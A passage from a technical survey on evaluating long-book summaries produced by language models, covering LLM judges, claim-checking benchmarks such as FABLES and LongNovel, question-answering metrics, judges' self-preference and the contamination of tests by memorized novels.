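A 40-sentence summary with four marked sentences scores 90%. Asking GPT-4 about the whole summary at once was cheaper, but it produced too many trivial questions.

Human reviewers agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's marks, close to the 79.7% they accepted from other people. This measures precision, the share of marks that are justified. Recall, the share of all confusing passages that were marked, was not measured because that would have required a complete list of the problems in each summary. A judge with perfect precision can still score a summary much too high. If 12 of 40 sentences are confusing and the judge correctly marks only six of them, the summary scores 85% instead of 70%.

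The average scores are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4 marked nearly as many sentences as people did. Merging scored 89.4% with people's marks and 90.8% with GPT-4's, while updating scored 82.1% and 82.4%. GPT-4 was more sensitive to omissions, though, and less sensitive to repetition and poor wording. People may also have missed many problems, so the similar scores don't show that people or GPT-4 found most of them.

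In a larger comparison with chunks of 2,048 tokens, merging scored higher than updating for every model that could do both. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with merging and 82.5% with updating, GPT-3.5-Turbo 84.2% and 67.0%, and Mixtral 81.5% and 64.5%.

These scores don't measure whether the summaries were true. In summaries of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning*, GPT-4 contradicted itself about a character's parents, while Claude 2 named the wrong mother. A judge without the book could notice GPT-4's contradiction but would have no reason to question Claude 2's statement, so a fluent but false summary can score well.

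### Checking claims against the book

Kim and colleagues tested whether models could replace the readers who had labeled claims for FABLES. They used seven books, each under 125,000 tokens, and 723 claims, of which readers had labeled 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful. They left out claims that had only partial support or that readers couldn't verify. Each model received one claim at a time and had to label it true or false.

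F1 combines precision and recall. For false claims, precision is the share of claims the judge calls false that really are false, and recall is the share of false claims it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last row of the table is a calculation for an imaginary judge that calls every claim true.

| Evidence given to the judge | Judge | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
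|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Quotations chosen by readers | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| Five passages found by a search program | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |
| None | Always "true" | 0.950 | 0 |

Claude's 0.955 is barely above the 0.950 that a judge could get without looking at the book, because 90% of the claims were true. The score for unfaithful claims is far more informative. Claude caught 41 of the 69 false claims and wrongly rejected 31 true ones, so its recall was 59% and its precision 57%. With only 69 false claims, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 48% to 70%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the claims come from just seven books.

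Of the false claims that Claude missed, 75% required indirect reasoning, compared with about half of all the false claims that Kim and colleagues classified. Readers' quotations helped GPT-4-Turbo less than the whole book did, probably because short passages often made sense only to someone who knew the story.

Claude called 72 claims false in total, almost the same number as the readers did, because it missed about as many false claims as it wrongly flagged true ones. This balance did not hold for each summarizing model separately.

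| Model that wrote the summaries | Claims | Called false by readers | Called false by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 141 | 1 (0.7%) | 7 (5.0%) |
| GPT-4 | 163 | 11 (6.7%) | 19 (11.7%) |
| Mixtral | 162 | 18 (11.1%) | 13 (8.0%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 124 | 17 (13.7%) | 13 (10.5%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 133 | 22 (16.5%) | 20 (15.0%) |

Readers ranked GPT-4 second, but it would rank fourth by Claude's labels. So a judge can estimate the overall error rate well and still rank the models wrongly.

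### How well newer models check long texts

These judges date from 2024. *LongNovel*, published in August 2026, tests newer ones on 600 summaries of texts between about 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Half of the summaries contain errors. The judge receives the text and a summary and rates their consistency from 0 to 5, and a rating below 3 counts as a rejection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries the judge rejects and the share of sound ones it accepts, so guessing gives 50%.

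| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

Some judges become less accurate as texts get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash, the most accurate at 100,000 tokens, does not. LongNovel nevertheless concludes that accuracy declines with length. The two longest settings have only 100 summaries each, so DeepSeek's 83% accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 90%. A vote among three models was no more accurate. Some judges rejected sound summaries because of a paraphrase, or reported an error and then offered a "correction" identical to the original sentence.

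The developers also tried checking summaries piece by piece. A program split each summary into short pieces and matched each with a passage from the text, and the summary passed only if every piece passed. GPT-5.2-chat improved from 81% to 83% at 64,000 tokens, but DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68% to 51%. Small mistakes add up under this rule. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces will reject 64% of sound summaries that have 20 pieces.

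The errors and their frequency are not fully realistic. Models inserted errors into some of the summaries on purpose. Other summaries were written by models, and two more models scored them before a third settled the label. Two people checked 204 of the test summaries. In FABLES, nearly every summary had at least one error, so a verdict on a whole summary would be of little use. A judge would have to identify the false claims.

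False alarms are a serious problem when false claims are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a judge correctly classifies 83% of the true claims and 83% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would reject about 42 of the 50 false ones and about 162 of the 950 true ones, so about four out of five rejected claims would be true.

Training can improve how well a small model checks claims. For *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) had one model reduce each of 479 public-domain books to a chapter-by-chapter outline about a tenth as long. They used the outlines to produce 19,000 true and false claims. Among the claims the researchers checked, 83% were free of problems when a model worked from the outlines, compared with 27% when it worked from the full book.

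As in NoCha, the claims came in pairs, and a model had to judge both correctly to get credit, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 27.9% to 76.0% on the researchers' own test, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha, where readers had written the claims. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest NoCha score at the time, 67.4%.

Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to details that readers ask about but outlines often omit. This matters for testing recursive decomposition because a judge trained on outlines may be weakest on the details that a summary tree tends to lose. The trained models also had more trouble with false claims than true ones. In one analysis, a Qwen model misjudged 97 false claims and 37 true ones.

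Checking short texts is much easier. Zhang and colleagues compared model judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences, mostly from short summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on only 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection. But without special training, it was barely better than chance on LongNovel's longest texts. Deng and colleagues also keep their judge's task short, by giving it only one excerpt of the novel at a time.

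Models used as judges differ in strictness even on short texts. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested them on brief descriptions of hotels and found that some consistently reported too many errors and others too few. The best automatic measure in that study had a correlation of 0.67 with human judgments.

### Judges that favor their own output

A model that gives its own summaries the highest scores isn't necessarily biased, since they may be the best. To separate bias from quality, researchers need readers' scores too. If J(X) is judge A's average score for summaries by model X, and R(X) is the readers' average on the same scale, then A's bias toward itself compared with model B is

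[J(A) − J(B)] − [R(A) − R(B)]

A judge that is equally harsh to everyone has a bias of zero.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, from March 2026, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade summaries by both models. For each of 25 classics, each model wrote five summaries from memory and five from the full text. The judges compared all 25 possible pairs of one summary from memory and one from the text. Both generally preferred the summaries written from the text, but GPT-4.1 judged those written from memory more favorably than Gemini did, whichever model had written them. The judges mostly agreed on which books were exceptions.

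This design can detect self-preference only indirectly, because both summaries in each pair came from the same model. GPT-4.1's leaning looks like a general preference for one kind of summary, but it could also have come from the order, since the prompt put the summary written from memory first. The judges had to choose the more complete summary without receiving the book, so they could have counted an invented event as extra information.

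The FABLES labels allow a more direct check. With the whole book available, GPT-4-Turbo caught 3 of the 17 false claims from its own summaries (18%) and 25 of the 52 from other models' summaries (48%). It wrongly rejected none of its own 107 true claims, but 48 of the other 547. Both differences favor its own work, and the second is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude caught 9 of GPT-4-Turbo's 17 false claims, so most of them could be detected.

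Claude showed no similar leniency. It wrongly rejected about 5% of the true claims in its own summaries and about 5% of those in the others. Its own summaries contained only one false claim in this sample, which it missed.

GPT-4-Turbo may have misread the same passages when it summarized the book and again when it checked the claims. Using a different model as the judge would help only if that model made different mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo probably did not recognize its own style, because another model, GPT-4, had rewritten the summaries as separate claims.

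### When a model could replace readers

A model judge doesn't have to be perfect, because human readers aren't perfect either. In the FABLES test, Claude's labels had a kappa of about 0.54 with the readers' labels. Two human readers had a kappa of 0.62 on the 115 claims they both labeled, with an interval wide enough to include Claude's figure. But the human readers probably had a harder task, because their claims included partly supported and unverifiable ones, which Kim and colleagues removed from Claude's test. A fair comparison would give a model and a second reader the same claims.

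It would also need many more false claims, roughly 140 to measure a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points. If 5% of claims are false, readers would have to label about 2,800 claims, or about 120 summaries with 23 claims each. At the $40 per summary that Kim and colleagues paid, the labels would cost about $4,900, and a second reader would double that. The summaries should come from current models and recent books, since the errors in old summaries may be easier to find.

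The judge's recall and false-alarm rate would then have to be similar for each method being compared. A judge that reads the whole book at once may share blind spots with a summarizer that does the same, as GPT-4-Turbo seems to have done. It would then overlook more of that summarizer's mistakes than of a summary tree's, making whole-book reading look better than it is. To rule this out, readers would have to label samples from both methods, and repeat this whenever the judge or the summarizer changed.

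A judge that passed this test could replace readers only for checking faithfulness. To replace them for checking coverage too, it would have to detect when a summary leaves out something important, such as the fact that Carver is Roman in *Divine Rivals*. Testing that would require readers to list what a good summary of each book should contain before they see the models' summaries.

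## Answering questions from the summary alone

One way to test a book summary is to have a question-answering model answer questions about the book from the summary alone. The questions serve as a list of what the summary should contain, and the model's score measures how much of that information the summary kept. This is an extrinsic test, meaning it scores a summary by how well it serves another task. If the questions already have reliable answers, nobody has to read the book or judge the summary.

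### From news articles to novels

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, used this approach on news. Their program hid a name in a sentence of the article, and a model had to fill the gap using only the summary. One version of the measure, now known as SummaQA, scores the words the model supplies, and another uses the probability the model gives to the right answer. On summaries of 100 articles, the probability version correlated only weakly with people's ratings of relevance (a rank correlation of 0.31), though more strongly than Rouge did (0.18).

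In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) describe QAGS, a measure that takes its questions from the summary instead. A model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary, and a mismatch suggests that the summary is wrong. On one set of news summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of accuracy, while no older measure exceeded 0.30. On a second set, whose summaries copied less of the articles' wording, its correlation was only 0.17.

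SummaQA mainly tests coverage, while QAGS tests faithfulness. A summary that left out half the plot could get a perfect QAGS score, because QAGS generates its questions from the summary and none would be about the missing half.

Wu and colleagues tested their summaries' coverage with the NarrativeQA questions, which people had written from Wikipedia plot summaries. To answer them, they used the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model without further training, giving it either the root summary or the joined summaries from one level below. The table compares this setup with two systems that worked from the stories themselves.

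| Text used to answer | Rouge-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Root summary, 175 billion parameters, full tree | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| One level below, 6 billion, full tree | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| One level below, 175 billion, full tree | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| One level below, 175 billion, first subtree | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Full story (ReadTwice) | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| Passages from the story (Retriever + Reader) | 32.0 | 11.1 |

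The best retrieval system scored about 11 points higher on Rouge-L than Wu and colleagues' system, with roughly a hundredth of the parameters, so their description of their results as competitive is generous by that metric. The two systems scored nearly the same on METEOR. When Bonomo and colleagues compared the two metrics on similar questions, METEOR agreed better with human rankings, so Rouge-L may overstate the gap.

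The larger summarizing model did better than the smaller one, and training on the full tree was again no better than training on the first subtree. The second result matches what readers of the 40 recent books found, which is modest evidence that the test measures something readers care about.

### What the score mixes together

A summary can score low even if it contains the needed facts, because the answering model may fail to find or combine them, or the scoring method may reject a correct paraphrase. A summary that lacks the facts can also score high if the model guesses correctly or already knows the story.

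Wu and colleagues ran controls to help separate these possibilities. They gave UnifiedQA an empty text to set a floor and the Wikipedia summary to set a ceiling. They also repeated the test with answering models of several sizes. Larger models did substantially better with every kind of summary but not with the empty text, so the improvement evidently didn't come from better guessing alone but from better use of the summaries. Wu and colleagues concluded that the answering model was a main bottleneck.

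The summaries also limited the scores. In *RAPTOR*, the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA could use passages from the story as well as a tree of summaries, and it scored 30.8 on Rouge-L, nine points more than it did with Wu and colleagues' summaries alone.

The floor and ceiling can give a rough estimate of what a summary kept. Suppose it contains the answers to a share k of the questions. Let c be the answering model's score when the answer is in the text, and f its score when it has no text. Then

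score = k × c + (1 − k) × f

k = (score − f) / (c − f)

In this invented example, three models answer questions from the same summary, which contains 30% of the answers.

| Answering model | Floor (f) | Ceiling (c) | Score with the summary | Estimated share kept (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader | 5% | 35% | 14% | 30% |
| Strong reader | 10% | 70% | 28% | 30% |
| Strong reader that remembers the book | 40% | 80% | 52% | 30% |

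The same summary gets raw scores from 14% to 52%, depending on which model answers the questions. A researcher who tested one summary with the weak reader and another with the model that had memorized the book could easily credit the second summary with the difference. The floor and ceiling must also come from the same answering model as the score, so Kočiský and colleagues' 2017 figures can't be used to adjust Wu and colleagues' results.

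When a model can answer most of the questions from memory, c and f are close, so a small error in the score causes a large error in k. GPT-3 would have been a poor choice for this test because it did so well without any summary.

The same calculation can estimate the loss between two levels of a tree. Going from the joined summaries to the root summary lowered Rouge-L from 21.0 to 18.5, a drop of 12%. But some of the 21.0 would have come from guessing. If guessing alone scored 13, for example, the final merge would have removed about a third of the remaining useful information.

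The formula relies on two assumptions that are only roughly true. One is that a question is as easy to answer from any summary that contains the answer as from Wikipedia's. The other is that when a summary lacks the answer, the model does no worse than it would with no text. A false statement in the summary can lead the model to a wrong answer when it might otherwise have guessed correctly, so the formula counts some errors as omissions. Partial information can also help the model, as when Wu and colleagues saw it correctly name England as the country in a story from a summary that mentioned only London.

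Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, measured how much error the answering and scoring steps introduce. They wrote questions from one news summary and had a model answer them from another. The model was poor at detecting when the second summary contained no answer. On questions that both the model and a human annotator classified as answerable, the annotator accepted 84% of the model's answers, but their average word-overlap score was only 47 out of 100.

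These errors partly cancel out over many questions. On one of their datasets, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.71 for summarizing systems, each tested on over 5,000 questions. It was only 0.36 for individual summaries, which had about 110 questions each. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per story, so if a model answers half of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval is about 18 percentage points either way. The test is therefore much better suited to comparing methods across its 355 test stories than to judging the summary of one book.

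A better scorer would remove some of the noise. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for models that read long texts, scores NarrativeQA answers with a model judge instead of word overlap. *LongSumEval* (2026) uses language models in its question-answering test and reports closer agreement with human judgments than SummaQA or Deutsch and colleagues' measure, especially on long documents.

### Giving the model the question first

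An ordinary summary has to contain the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in a version of the tree that included the question at every node. They judged the final outputs themselves, so the result did not depend on UnifiedQA or word overlap.

| Result for 100 questions | Ordinary tree | Question in every step |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly matched a reference answer | 10 | 29 |
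| Partly correct, or the answer could be inferred | 12 | 8 |
| Neither | 78 | 63 |

The measured gain was 19, but with only 100 questions per method, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 30. The summarizing model, passage size and method of dividing the story were all the same, so the gain is still strong evidence that many answers were lost because the model had no guidance on what to keep.

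Some of the gain may come from information in the question itself. For example, a model summarizing the early scene can use the *Jacob's Ladder* question as a cue to look for a fatal injury. This is easier than discovering the connection between the scenes, which an overseer might need when nobody suspects that a connection exists.

Answering questions this way also takes many summaries, because each question needs its own tree. An average NarrativeQA test story would need about 110 summaries for an ordinary tree, but about 3,300 for 30 questions.

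*DTCRS* builds a separate summary tree for each question. A model divides the question into subquestions, and a program groups passages around them before summarizing each group. In one comparison, building this tree took 41 seconds, while building RAPTOR's general-purpose tree took 214. But RAPTOR can reuse its tree for other questions about the same text, so by the sixth question, DTCRS would have taken longer in total.

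On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test with much shorter texts, DTCRS answered 74.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for RAPTOR. On NarrativeQA, it scored 26.0 on Rouge-L, above RAPTOR's 25.0 but below ordinary passage retrieval's 26.5. The developers attribute this result to the questions, which they describe as mostly simple, such as "Who is Eve?"

That explanation does not fit well with the many NarrativeQA questions about how events are related. The NarrativeQA result is also weak evidence about question-specific trees, because DTCRS builds one only when a model classifies the question as needing it, and it classified almost none of the NarrativeQA questions that way. For the rest, DTCRS only retrieved passages. *Recursive Abstractive Processing for Retrieval in Dynamic Datasets* (2024) reports that summarizing with the question in view clearly beat its other methods on NarrativeQA.

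A summary written for one question may be worse for others. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) describes a way to measure this with single paragraphs. A model writes one summary for a reader whose questions are unknown and another for a known question, and the researchers test both on the known question and on hidden ones. The same design would work for a summary tree, as long as the hidden questions covered more of the book than its plot summary does.

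### When the questions come from another summary

NarrativeQA's questions cover only what the Wikipedia summaries contain, so a model's summary scores higher when it includes the same material as Wikipedia's. Including a theme that Wikipedia left out earns no credit, and may lower the score by taking space from material the questions cover.

The ceiling has the same problem, because people wrote the questions from the Wikipedia summary, so it contains nearly all the answers. An equally good summary by another person would probably omit some of those facts and score lower. A fairer ceiling would be the score of a summary by someone who had read the book but had no part in producing the questions. If that summary scored only slightly above the model's, the remaining gap between the model's summary and Wikipedia's would not be a sign of failure.

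Taking questions from a summary tree would be worse. *Recursive Abstractive Processing for Retrieval in Dynamic Datasets* describes generating difficult questions by picking a node from a RAPTOR tree and asking a model to write a question about its text. This is a practical way to get questions that draw on several passages, but it would make a poor test of what such trees lose, because any fact the tree has already lost can't become a question. Du and colleagues avoid part of the problem by giving their question-writing model passages from the novel along with the encyclopedia text.

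### Generating questions from the book

*BookAsSumQA*, published in November 2025, generates its questions without using a summary of the book. It tests summaries that concentrate on one aspect of a story, such as its romance or its mystery. Its developers used 30 books from BookSum and treated 14 literary genres as aspects. For each book, they produced the questions as follows:

1. A program cut the text into chunks of 1,200 characters, and GPT-4o-mini listed the characters, events and concepts in each chunk and the relationships between them. Each relationship got a description, keywords and an importance score from 1 to 10.
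2. The program merged these into a network covering the whole book. When a relationship appeared again, its new importance score was added to the old one.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question and answer for each of up to 100 relationships with a total score of at least 10.
4. For each genre, the program chose the five questions whose keywords were closest in meaning to the genre's name.

Each summary could have at most 300 tokens. A model then answered the five questions from the summary, or replied that it didn't know. The table gives Rouge-1 scores for summaries written for the genre and for general summaries produced by the same methods.

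| Method | Genre summary | General summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical merging, GPT-4o-mini | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| Hierarchical merging, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4 | 19.9 |
| Incremental updating, GPT-4o-mini | 21.9 | 20.6 |
| Incremental updating, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Ordinary passage retrieval | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| LightRAG, retrieval using a network | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| GraphRAG, summaries of parts of a network | 14.7 | 15.1 |

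Knowing the genre helped most methods, but only by one to three points. Merging scored slightly higher than updating. It also beat passage retrieval on books under 20,000 words (25.7 against 22.1), but the two scored about the same on books over 200,000 words (20.5 against 20.6). The developers concluded that retrieval is more practical for long books because it can reuse one index for every genre. That is a sensible argument about efficiency, but nearly equal scores on 12 long books don't show that retrieval preserves more of the story.

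The test has no baseline for answering without any text, so some of the 20 or so points that most methods get could come from common words or from the answering model's memory. The books, which include *Vanity Fair*, are out of copyright, and the developers acknowledge that models may have used outside knowledge.

Some of the published examples also raise doubts. The program always picks five questions per genre, even if none fits. One "fantasy" question for *Vanity Fair* is about what complicates the friendship between George and Rawdon, and the answer mentions romantic rivalry and gambling. The example retrieval-based romance summary for *Vanity Fair* is about Dorothea Brooke and Mr. Casaubon, who are characters in *Middlemarch*. The example may just be mislabeled, but if the program searched the wrong book, the retrieval scores are too low.

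The larger difficulty for testing recursive decomposition is that the network is also built from small chunks. Adding up importance scores favors relationships that appear repeatedly, which are also the facts most likely to remain in a summary tree. A clue that looks trivial in its own chunk, like the muddy boots, would get a low score and never become a question. The summary could also omit the clue without losing points.

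The developers did not compare their scores with human judgments, although this was done for SummaQA and QAGS on news. Without that comparison, there is no way to know whether a reader would notice the difference between summaries that score 22.5 and 20.7.

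## Separating what a model read from what it remembered

When a model correctly answers a question about *Pride and Prejudice*, it may have found the answer in the text or learned it beforehand. Its training data probably included the novel, study guides and the Wikipedia page. An answer from memory doesn't show how well a summary tree works.

Memory can also hide the tree's main weakness. A model that remembers how a mystery ends can keep the muddy boots in its summary of the first chapter, even though nothing in that chapter shows they matter. The tree would then seem to preserve clues that it would lose in a new book, or in a real task whose outcome nobody knows yet.

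When Wu and colleagues tried GPT-3 as the question-answering model on NarrativeQA, they found strong evidence that it was answering from memory. Without the story or a summary, it beat the best published results on every metric except Rouge-L, where it came very close. The best earlier systems had used the full stories.

The researchers used UnifiedQA, which did not have this problem, for their main results. But the model that wrote the summaries was a version of GPT-3, and it had learned to summarize from books in GPT-3's original training data. Labelers noticed that it used the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter when the *Star Wars* passage did not mention this. When the researchers replaced many names in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort, even though they had renamed that character.

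Some of these additions were wrong. A summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a 2020 prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, included characters from the trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. In another case, the model replaced a fictional actor with a real one.

### Which novels GPT-4 had memorized

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested how well GPT-4 and ChatGPT had memorized 571 works of English-language fiction. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book, each containing only one name, that of a character. They hid the name and asked the model to guess it. One of the researchers tried the task without outside help and got none right. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

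GPT-4 guessed 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter book and 62% in *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on bestsellers and 2% on novels by Black authors.

The task measures memory of exact passages, so a model with a low score may still have learned the book's plot. It could have learned who the murderer is from a Wikipedia page, for example, without being trained on the novel's text.

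GPT-4 did better on books whose sentences appeared more often online. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between its score and the number of Google results was 0.74. For later books, the correlation was 0.37, and many of the matching pages were reviews, study guides and quizzes. The books that students and reviewers discuss most are therefore the riskiest to use in a test.

The researchers also checked whether memory affected other tasks. When GPT-4 estimated a book's publication year from a 250-word passage, its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books it had memorized most and 14.5 years for the 10% it had memorized least. The evidence was inconclusive on whether memory also helped it estimate how much time passed within a passage. Memory seems to help most when the answer is a fact about the book, as it is for many questions about plot.

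GPT-4's wrong guesses were also about four times as likely to be names from books it had memorized as names from books it had barely memorized. This resembles the mistake in the *Hunger Games* summary.

BookSum, the collection of classics and study-guide summaries, has both kinds of problem. Its test set includes *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, for which GPT-4 guessed 61% of the names. Chang and colleagues, who developed BooookScore, found that GPT-4 could complete several of BookSum's reference summaries from their opening words. Wu and colleagues could not rule out that their model had seen these books, but after inspecting the trees they believed its summaries mostly reflected the text.

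### Summaries written without the book

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (March 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could summarize books from memory alone, compared with summarizing them from the full text. It used 25 classics, ranging from *A Doll's House*, with under 30,000 words, to *The Count of Monte Cristo*, with nearly half a million. For the summaries from memory, the models received only the title and author. For the full-text summaries, they received the book and an instruction not to use anything they already knew about it.

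Each book's score was the number of pairs in which the judge found the summary from memory more complete, minus the number in which it found the summary from the text more complete. With 25 pairs per book, scores could range from −25 to 25. A score of −21 with no ties means that the summary from memory won 2 of the 25 pairs. The average score was negative for both models, regardless of which one was the judge, and many books scored below −20. Having the text usually helped, even for books that were certainly in the models' training data.

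There were four main exceptions:

- ***Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*** scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −25 and −3 when GPT-4.1 did.
- ***Ulysses*** had positive scores in most settings, though they varied widely.
- ***The Count of Monte Cristo*** scored above 20 for some combinations of writer and judge.

Some of Gemini's summaries from the text of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. Gemini tended to summarize chapter by chapter, and the poem has many chapters. The researchers thought the summaries of *Monte Cristo* from memory did well because models overlook material in the middle of very long texts. They did not test this, and length can't explain the result for *Hamlet*, which is a short play.

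The study shows that a model can sometimes write a more complete summary without the book than with it. It can't show how well the models read, because nobody can verify that they followed the instruction to ignore memorized material. Summaries written with the book may still include a good deal of it.

### Using new books

Researchers usually guard against remembered answers by choosing books published after the model's training data ends, as Wu and colleagues did with their 40 books from 2020.

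A new book can retell an older story. One of the 40, *Midnight Sun*, retells the plot of *Twilight* (2005) from another character's point of view. General knowledge may help too. In the NoCha test, which used mostly new books, Karpinska and colleagues found that six commercial models judged 56% of claim pairs correctly for historical fiction but 39% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. They suggested that models may rely more on knowledge from training when a story is set in the real world.

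Kim and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge claims about the new books in FABLES without giving it any evidence. Its F1 for false claims was slightly below 0.174, the score it would have got by calling every claim false. This suggests it had not memorized the books, though it may also have labeled claims false because it had no evidence for them.

A model may remember a copyrighted book, so testing on copyrighted books is not a substitute for testing on new ones. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to take notes on books, assumes that models are unlikely to have memorized the novels in the NovelQA test that are not publicly released. But GPT-4 correctly guessed 49% of the names in *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which is under copyright.

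Researchers can also search for existing summaries. Chang and colleagues found none online for their 100 recent books, only reviews that didn't give away the plot. Finding none lowers the risk that a model is recalling a summary, but a search can miss pages, and it doesn't show whether the novel's text was in the training data. Summaries of popular books also appear quickly, so the search has to be done close to the training cutoff.

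Kim and Kim instead compared their model's wording with BookSum's reference summaries. Only 2% of four-word sequences and 0.15% of eight-word sequences matched, so they concluded that the model had not memorized the references. That may be right, but a model that remembered a plot could retell it in new words and pass the same check.

### Changing the text

Replacing names is easy, but it can fail, as the Voldemort example shows. Karpinska and colleagues found the same weakness in another test that swaps the names in novels. Given excerpts from the altered books, GPT-4-Turbo recognized the originals and identified which names had changed. Yang and Jin argue that replacing names in summarized novels largely solves the problem. A summary removes the original wording, but a model may still recognize a distinctive plot.

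*XL²Bench* (2024) goes further by replacing key information and inserting an unrelated short story as a chapter. A model can't answer questions about the inserted story from its memory of the novel. But because the story sits in one chapter, these questions don't test whether a summary tree can connect distant events.

Changing an important fact could reveal more. If researchers altered *Jacob's Ladder* so that a bullet killed Jacob, a model that still answered "a bayonet" would be relying on memory. The researchers would have to change every scene that depended on the weapon, which is much more work in a novel than replacing names.

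### Asking the questions without the book

A closed-book control gives the model the same questions but no text. Scores vary greatly between tests. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a study of questions about literature, a model got 44.1% right from memory, although the automatic judge gave no verdict on 45 of the 104 answers. In SagaScale, where Du and colleagues had filtered out questions that models could answer from memory, the best closed-book score was 11.7%.

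Removing questions this way probably discards those about the best-known plot points and leaves more obscure ones. It also works only for the models that took part, and a newer model may remember more.

Karpinska and colleagues point out a more basic limitation. A model may fail to recall a story from a question alone but recall it once given the text. The closed-book score can therefore understate how much memory helps.

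The control also has to cover the model that writes the summaries. Wu and colleagues' test with an empty text measured what UnifiedQA could answer by itself, but not what GPT-3 had added to the summaries from memory. To measure that, the summarizing model could write a summary from the book's title alone, and the answering model could answer the same questions from that summary.

A labeler can also compare each summary in the tree with the text the model received. If the summary contains a true fact about the book that is absent from that text, such as Leia's parentage, the fact probably came from memory. But if the model mentions the muddy boots because it remembers the ending, the labeler has no reason to suspect memory, since the boots are in the text.

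### Borrowing unpublished stories

Subbiah and colleagues avoided the problem almost entirely by borrowing 25 short stories that their writers had never put online. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, they measured perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each next token. The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* had a perplexity of 1.3, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1/1.3, or 77%. The unpublished stories had perplexities between 9.2 and 21.6, or probabilities of about 11% to 5%.

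This measurement relied on a small Llama 2 model because GPT-4 and Claude did not provide the necessary probabilities. Together with the authors' assurances, it is still convincing evidence. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and a larger Llama 2 model all made factual mistakes in more than half of their summaries.

The stories were too short to replace novels in a test of deep summary trees. Using commercial models also meant sending the stories to outside companies. The researchers asked the companies not to train on the stories or store them for long, and warned the writers about the risk.

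### Why a set of new books expires

A book is new only to models trained before it came out. Wu and colleagues could reasonably assume in 2021 that GPT-3 had never seen the bestsellers of 2020, but that assumption isn't safe for a model trained in 2026, because readers have since reviewed and summarized those books online. Wu and colleagues also posted the human-written and model-written summaries from their study on a public website, so a later model may have trained on those too.

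The same is happening to the 2023 and 2024 books in FABLES and NoCha. Withholding most of NoCha's claims does not keep the novels or discussions of them out of training data, so Karpinska and colleagues planned to keep adding books.

Progress is hard to measure because test books expire. If a 2026 model does better than a 2021 model on the 2020 bestsellers, it may be better at summarizing, or it may have learned about the books in training. Testing only the new model on new books doesn't separate these explanations, since those books may be easier. The fairest comparison runs both models on books newer than either, which requires access to the old model and another round of human reading.

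### Subtracting memory from a score

A result is much easier to interpret if researchers report the closed-book score beside it. Let m be the share of questions a model answers correctly without the text, and s the share it answers correctly with a summary. With m as the floor, s as the score and a ceiling of 100%, the formula for estimating what a summary kept becomes

(s − m) / (1 − m)

This is the share of the remaining questions that the summary helped answer. In this invented example, the same model answers 100 questions about famous novels and 100 about new ones.

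| | Famous novels | New novels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any text (m) | 40 | 10 |
| Correct with the summary (s) | 70 | 55 |
| Simple difference | 30 | 45 |
| Share of remaining questions answered | 30/60 = 50% | 45/90 = 50% |

The tree looks better on famous novels than on new ones by raw score and worse by simple subtraction, but the adjusted scores are equal. Simple subtraction understates the tree's performance on famous novels because the summary could add at most 60 correct answers there, compared with 90 for the new ones.

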